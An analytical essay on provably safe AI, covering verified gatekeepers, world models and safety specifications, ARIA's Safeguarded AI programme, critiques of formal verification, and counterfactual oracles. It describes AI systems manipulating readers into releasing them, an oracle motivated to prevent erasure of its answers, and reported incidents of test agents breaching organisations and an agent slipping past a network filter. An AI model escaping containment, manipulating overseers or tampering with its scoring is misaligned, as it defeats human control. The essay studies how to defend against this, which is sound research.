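Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the programs on these chips to be ordinary code, because neural networks look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover how to do a task, and AI would then rewrite what they had learned as code. It could do this through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. A network could also describe its own methods, as a scientist does, but Tegmark and Omohundro concede that this may take human-level AI, and some researchers think it would be too late by then.

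Tegmark and Omohundro call their plan the only path to controllable AI. A computer has finitely many states, so if a mathematical model of it can never break a safety rule, a proof of that exists. They conclude that if there is no proof, there must be a way to break the rule, and a powerful AI may find it. Because this argument covers only finite systems, it avoids the nonstandard models of arithmetic that undermine Omohundro's more general claim. But the proof that a program is safe may be too long for anyone to write down, since even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466.

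The argument supports a weaker conclusion than "the only path". People have no guarantee without a proof, but a proof still leaves a gap between the formal model and the real world.

### Adding a model of the world

A gate can guarantee the form of an AI's output, but people care more about what the output causes. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, describe a family of designs that would provide guarantees about effects. Each design has three parts:

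- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI controls the valve that fills a water tank. In the world model, the water rises by at most 2 cm a minute while the valve is open and doesn't rise while it is closed. The specification requires the level never to exceed 300 cm. If the AI sets the valve once a minute, and the verifier proves that the AI never sets it to open when the level is above 298 cm, the tank can't overflow in the model. A gate that only checked the form of the valve commands couldn't prove this.

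In reality, a storm might also fill the tank. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for such errors. If the world model is wrong at any step with probability at most ε, the guarantee holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If the chance of an error is at most one in 10,000 each minute, the tank is safe for a week with probability at least 36%, which is a weak guarantee. A capable, hostile AI makes this worse because, unlike a storm, it would look for actions whose effects the model gets wrong. The bound ε therefore has to hold for the worst actions the AI could choose.

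Each part can be weak or strong, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options:

| Part | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that people have proved to be a sound simplification of physical laws |
| Safety specification | Rules in English that a black-box AI interprets | Handwritten formulas for comprehensive safety |
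| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough to read |

A specification that holds in every possible world, and so needs no world model, is at the top of their scale for world models. "The box prints only two numbers" comes close, since it requires assumptions about the computer but none about the people who read the numbers.

### How ARIA's plans changed

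Dalrymple took the idea to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. His 2024 thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI act only within agreed limits. AI would help experts build the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that was easy to verify. If the controller failed verification while running, a more cautious backup would take over.

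Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate this on something like balancing an electricity grid. He also wanted to persuade countries to use superhuman AI only inside such systems. In his simplified model, this becomes rational if the research takes less than 15 years and the restricted systems deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. He estimated that current perceptions were 30 years and 3%.

The programme then changed direction. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. Many of the abilities he had planned to pay a specialist team to develop would probably arrive anyway, so ARIA cancelled that work. Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in May 2026.

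| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Show that AI can do valuable work behind a gatekeeper | Build tools that let AI agents produce verified software and models on a large scale |
| First applications | Systems such as electricity grids or supply chains | Cybersecurity |
| Specialised machine learning | One major research effort | Cancelled, with £18 million moved to the tools |
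| How it would reduce the risk from AI | International agreement on gatekeepers, and better defences against rogue AI | A society that is harder to attack |

Ammann explains that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA gave up its original route because AI moved faster than politics, but neither reason shows that a gatekeeper can't work. The programme may still verify controllers for physical systems as its tools improve. But Dalrymple said its most likely first demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, which would protect a power station from an AI but wouldn't contain the AI.

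Ammann also lists as an open question whether the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. Proofs don't remove this question. People will use AI to help write and review specifications, so how much they gain still depends on how reliable and well-intentioned that AI is.

### Can a proof reach the physical world?

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has complete rules for biology or for the behaviour of crowds. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to require a proof that a sequence is safe for people. Dickson argues that to predict a new virus's effects, you would have to simulate a human body for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

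A simulation also needs accurate data to start from. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would require about 1.4 million petabytes.

Verification covers only part of the risk, even where engineers already use it. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used it on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in a Mars mission, so even perfect software would leave about 80%. Similarly, a buyer who receives a proof about a DNA machine still has to check whether the physical machine matches the one the proof describes.

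Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete theory of everyday conditions, because the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything outside extreme environments such as black holes. Such a theory doesn't help much in practice, since nobody can use the equations for a virus's particles to calculate what the virus does to a patient.

His other reply is better. You can often prove something about a system without simulating it. Consider a weight on a frictionless spring, where m is the weight's mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x its distance from the resting point:

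```
energy E = ½mv² + ½kx²       this never changes
½kx² ≤ E, so x ≤ √(2E/k)     at every moment, forever
```

If E is 2 joules and k is 100 newtons per metre, the weight never moves more than 20 cm from its resting point. The constant energy is an invariant, like the one in Hoare's division program. Ammann hopes to extend the method to systems too complicated for a handwritten formula by training a neural network to supply a suitable function and then checking that the function works.

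Omohundro adds that engineers don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones that are easy to verify. This is true of a lock or a valve, but nobody designed the human immune system, and no known invariant separates harmless DNA from dangerous DNA.

The obvious compromise is a narrower rule. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. The proof requires a list of sequences but no simulated patients, so Dickson's objection doesn't apply. But an AI more capable than its designers might invent a pathogen that isn't on the list, and the proof wouldn't cover it. The guarantees engineers can provide therefore tend to cover only the dangers people already know how to describe.

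### Writing down "harm"

Even with a perfect model of the world, somebody has to define what the AI must avoid. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on almost any fact about the person who follows it. You could instead forbid advice the AI believes is harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases.

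A substitute that is easy to measure may fail once an AI optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a medical chatbot's specification measures harm by hospital admissions. This might work well in normal use, because people who get bad advice often end up in hospital. But the chatbot could meet the specification by persuading sick people to stay at home. A more capable AI is likely to find more of these loopholes.

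A more careful attempt in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis limits the probability that the AI injures somebody who would have been fine if the AI had done nothing. "Injured" still needs a definition, and the comparison can give debatable results. If an AI that dispatches ambulances saves ten people but reaches an eleventh too late, and the old system would have saved that person, the formula counts only the eleventh.

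Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies:

- A whole system may be easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can write a formula for which camera images contain a pedestrian, but engineers can require a car to keep a minimum distance from every object.
- A specification can be stricter than necessary, as long as everything it permits is safe.
- AI can help by finding cases in which two proposed specifications disagree, so that people can decide which one they meant.
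- Most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, so they face the same difficulty.

If nobody can define harm, no method, including proof, can guarantee its absence. A containment proof avoids the need to define harm by covering something simpler, such as which files may change, but it doesn't rule out any harm done within those limits.

### Would anyone use it?

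Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on random inputs. He estimates that about a million developers use it. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk giving his personal views, he says he likes formal verification but thinks its supporters promise too much.

He considers even a small language model, with a few billion numbers, far too large to verify. Treating those numbers as exact would make the proof easier, but it wouldn't apply to the program that actually runs, because computers round. In the usual 64-bit format, for instance, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 comes out as 0.

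He also thinks a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people list specific threats and work out how each might happen. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety plan makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The two approaches overlap, since a good list of threats would be a sensible first draft of a world model.

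Dalrymple and colleagues dispute the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can do so, an accurate enough model must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while the verifier has to judge every action the AI might propose. A fraudster may know that one email will fool a particular clerk without being able to predict the effect of every possible email.

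Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making general AI safe. He doubts that ordinary code can match machine learning at what it does best, so he expects that companies that used only ordinary code would fall behind. Tegmark and Omohundro had argued instead that neural networks are special because they learn well, and that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as efficiently. This may be true of an algorithm that someone has extracted. But nobody has shown how to extract everything a large language model can do, so Hatfield-Dodds has the stronger argument for now.

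He also doubts that people can stay safe by building only tools that answer questions. Anyone can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and automatically carrying out each answer.

These objections are strongest against the plan to replace neural networks with proved code. They are weaker against putting verified software around a network, which leaves the network's abilities intact. Competition still matters in that case, because a defence that makes agents complete fewer tasks, as CaMeL did, costs money. A company under pressure may switch off such a defence, which the proof can't prevent.

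### When the permitted answer is the danger

Suppose all of these problems were solved and an AI could affect the world only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that it might still trick, bribe or blackmail its readers into giving it more control. Tegmark and Omohundro agree that advanced AI will probably be able to manipulate people, which is why they don't want small groups of people to control dangerous machines.

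A world model could in principle include the person who reads the AI's output. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the AI's actions to be safe in every case, much as containment verification allows the AI to return any action. This may work for a self-driving car, because a pedestrian can't run at 100 km/h. For the reader of a message, the list would have to include everything the message might persuade them to do. No message is provably safe if the list includes releasing the AI, and leaving that out means assuming, without proof, that the reader won't do it.

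Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore try to remove the motive for manipulation. Kumar's verified box implements their counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. For a question with a numerical answer, the rule could be:

```
answer erased, so nobody reads it:    reward = −(truth − answer)²
answer read:                          reward = 0, whatever happens afterwards
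```

Under this formula, the oracle gets its best expected score by honestly reporting the average of what it expects. Suppose a company's profit will be either 0 or 10, with equal probability. An answer of 5 scores −25 in both cases, while an answer of 8 scores −64 or −4, which averages −34.

The oracle must not be able to influence whether its answers are erased. This formula gives it an incentive to prevent erasure, since zero is better than a negative score. Verified software should protect the random choice and the scoring program.

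The design makes the oracle much less useful in several ways:

- **It can answer only questions that a machine can score.** To ask whether a medical treatment works, people must be prepared to test the treatment whenever erasure occurs, and to let the automatic system read the result.
- **It learns only from erased answers.** If 1% of answers are erased, 1,000 lessons require about 100,000 questions.
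- **Erased questions stay unanswered.** People can't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this. It would then predict a world in which they had read the second oracle's answer.
- **Its answers can be wrong once people read them.** The oracle predicts what will happen if nobody sees the prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the last problem by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after people saw a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on the predictions that people read.

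Their low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a short list of answers, has a related weakness. People always see its answer, so it may pick a prediction that comes true because they saw it. If it predicts that a share will rise, investors may buy the share and push up its price.

Neither design suits a coding agent or an assistant that sends emails, because people want to use the results. The counterfactual design also removes only one reason for an oracle to mislead people. An oracle that honestly predicts which poison will work does harm without manipulating anybody, and a confident mistake can mislead a reader as much as a lie can.

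### A solid slice of Swiss cheese

Quinn Dougherty is less hopeful than Tegmark and Omohundro but less doubtful than Dickson. People who work on security often compare their defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an attack gets through only if the holes line up. Dougherty regards a proved module as one slice. The proof shows that the program meets its specification, but the specification may not match the world, and the program may still be open to attack through side channels such as timing.

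He therefore doesn't expect a verified box to hold an arbitrarily capable superintelligence. He bets that AI will become extremely good at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous, and that people could use the time between to build boxes and strengthen software such as SSH and the systems that run power grids. An AI that copied itself out of a laboratory would then find less to take over. Omohundro has told him that he would rather close the gap between the specification and the world than settle for layers.

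Dougherty's view fits the evidence better. The software proofs in HACMS and seL4 have held up well, while nobody has proved a comparable result about human bodies or minds. But a proved layer has an advantage over most others, because if the proof's assumptions are true, an attacker gains nothing by repeating the kinds of attack it rules out.

It matters which layer of protection has the flaw. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports breaches during misconfigured evaluations. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent in training had got past a network filter and reached an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

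The Anthropic case is a configuration failure. A proof that a sandbox enforces its settings doesn't help if the settings are wrong. Similarly, a verified lock still opens for anyone who guesses its code, and Tegmark and Omohundro mention a report that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years.

In the OpenAI case, enforcement failed. If the filter had a bug, a verified filter might have prevented the escape. If the agent found a route that the filter didn't cover, engineers would have needed to prove the assumption that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which concerns every route out of the network.

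No agent in either account had to persuade a person to let it out. Better-configured and verified boundaries could have prevented these failures, though they would not stop an AI that persuades its readers through permitted answers. ARIA's firewall is meant to enforce boundaries. Operators also need tools to check that boundaries are configured correctly, by comparing the actual settings with the intended policy, as Cedar's solver does for access rules.
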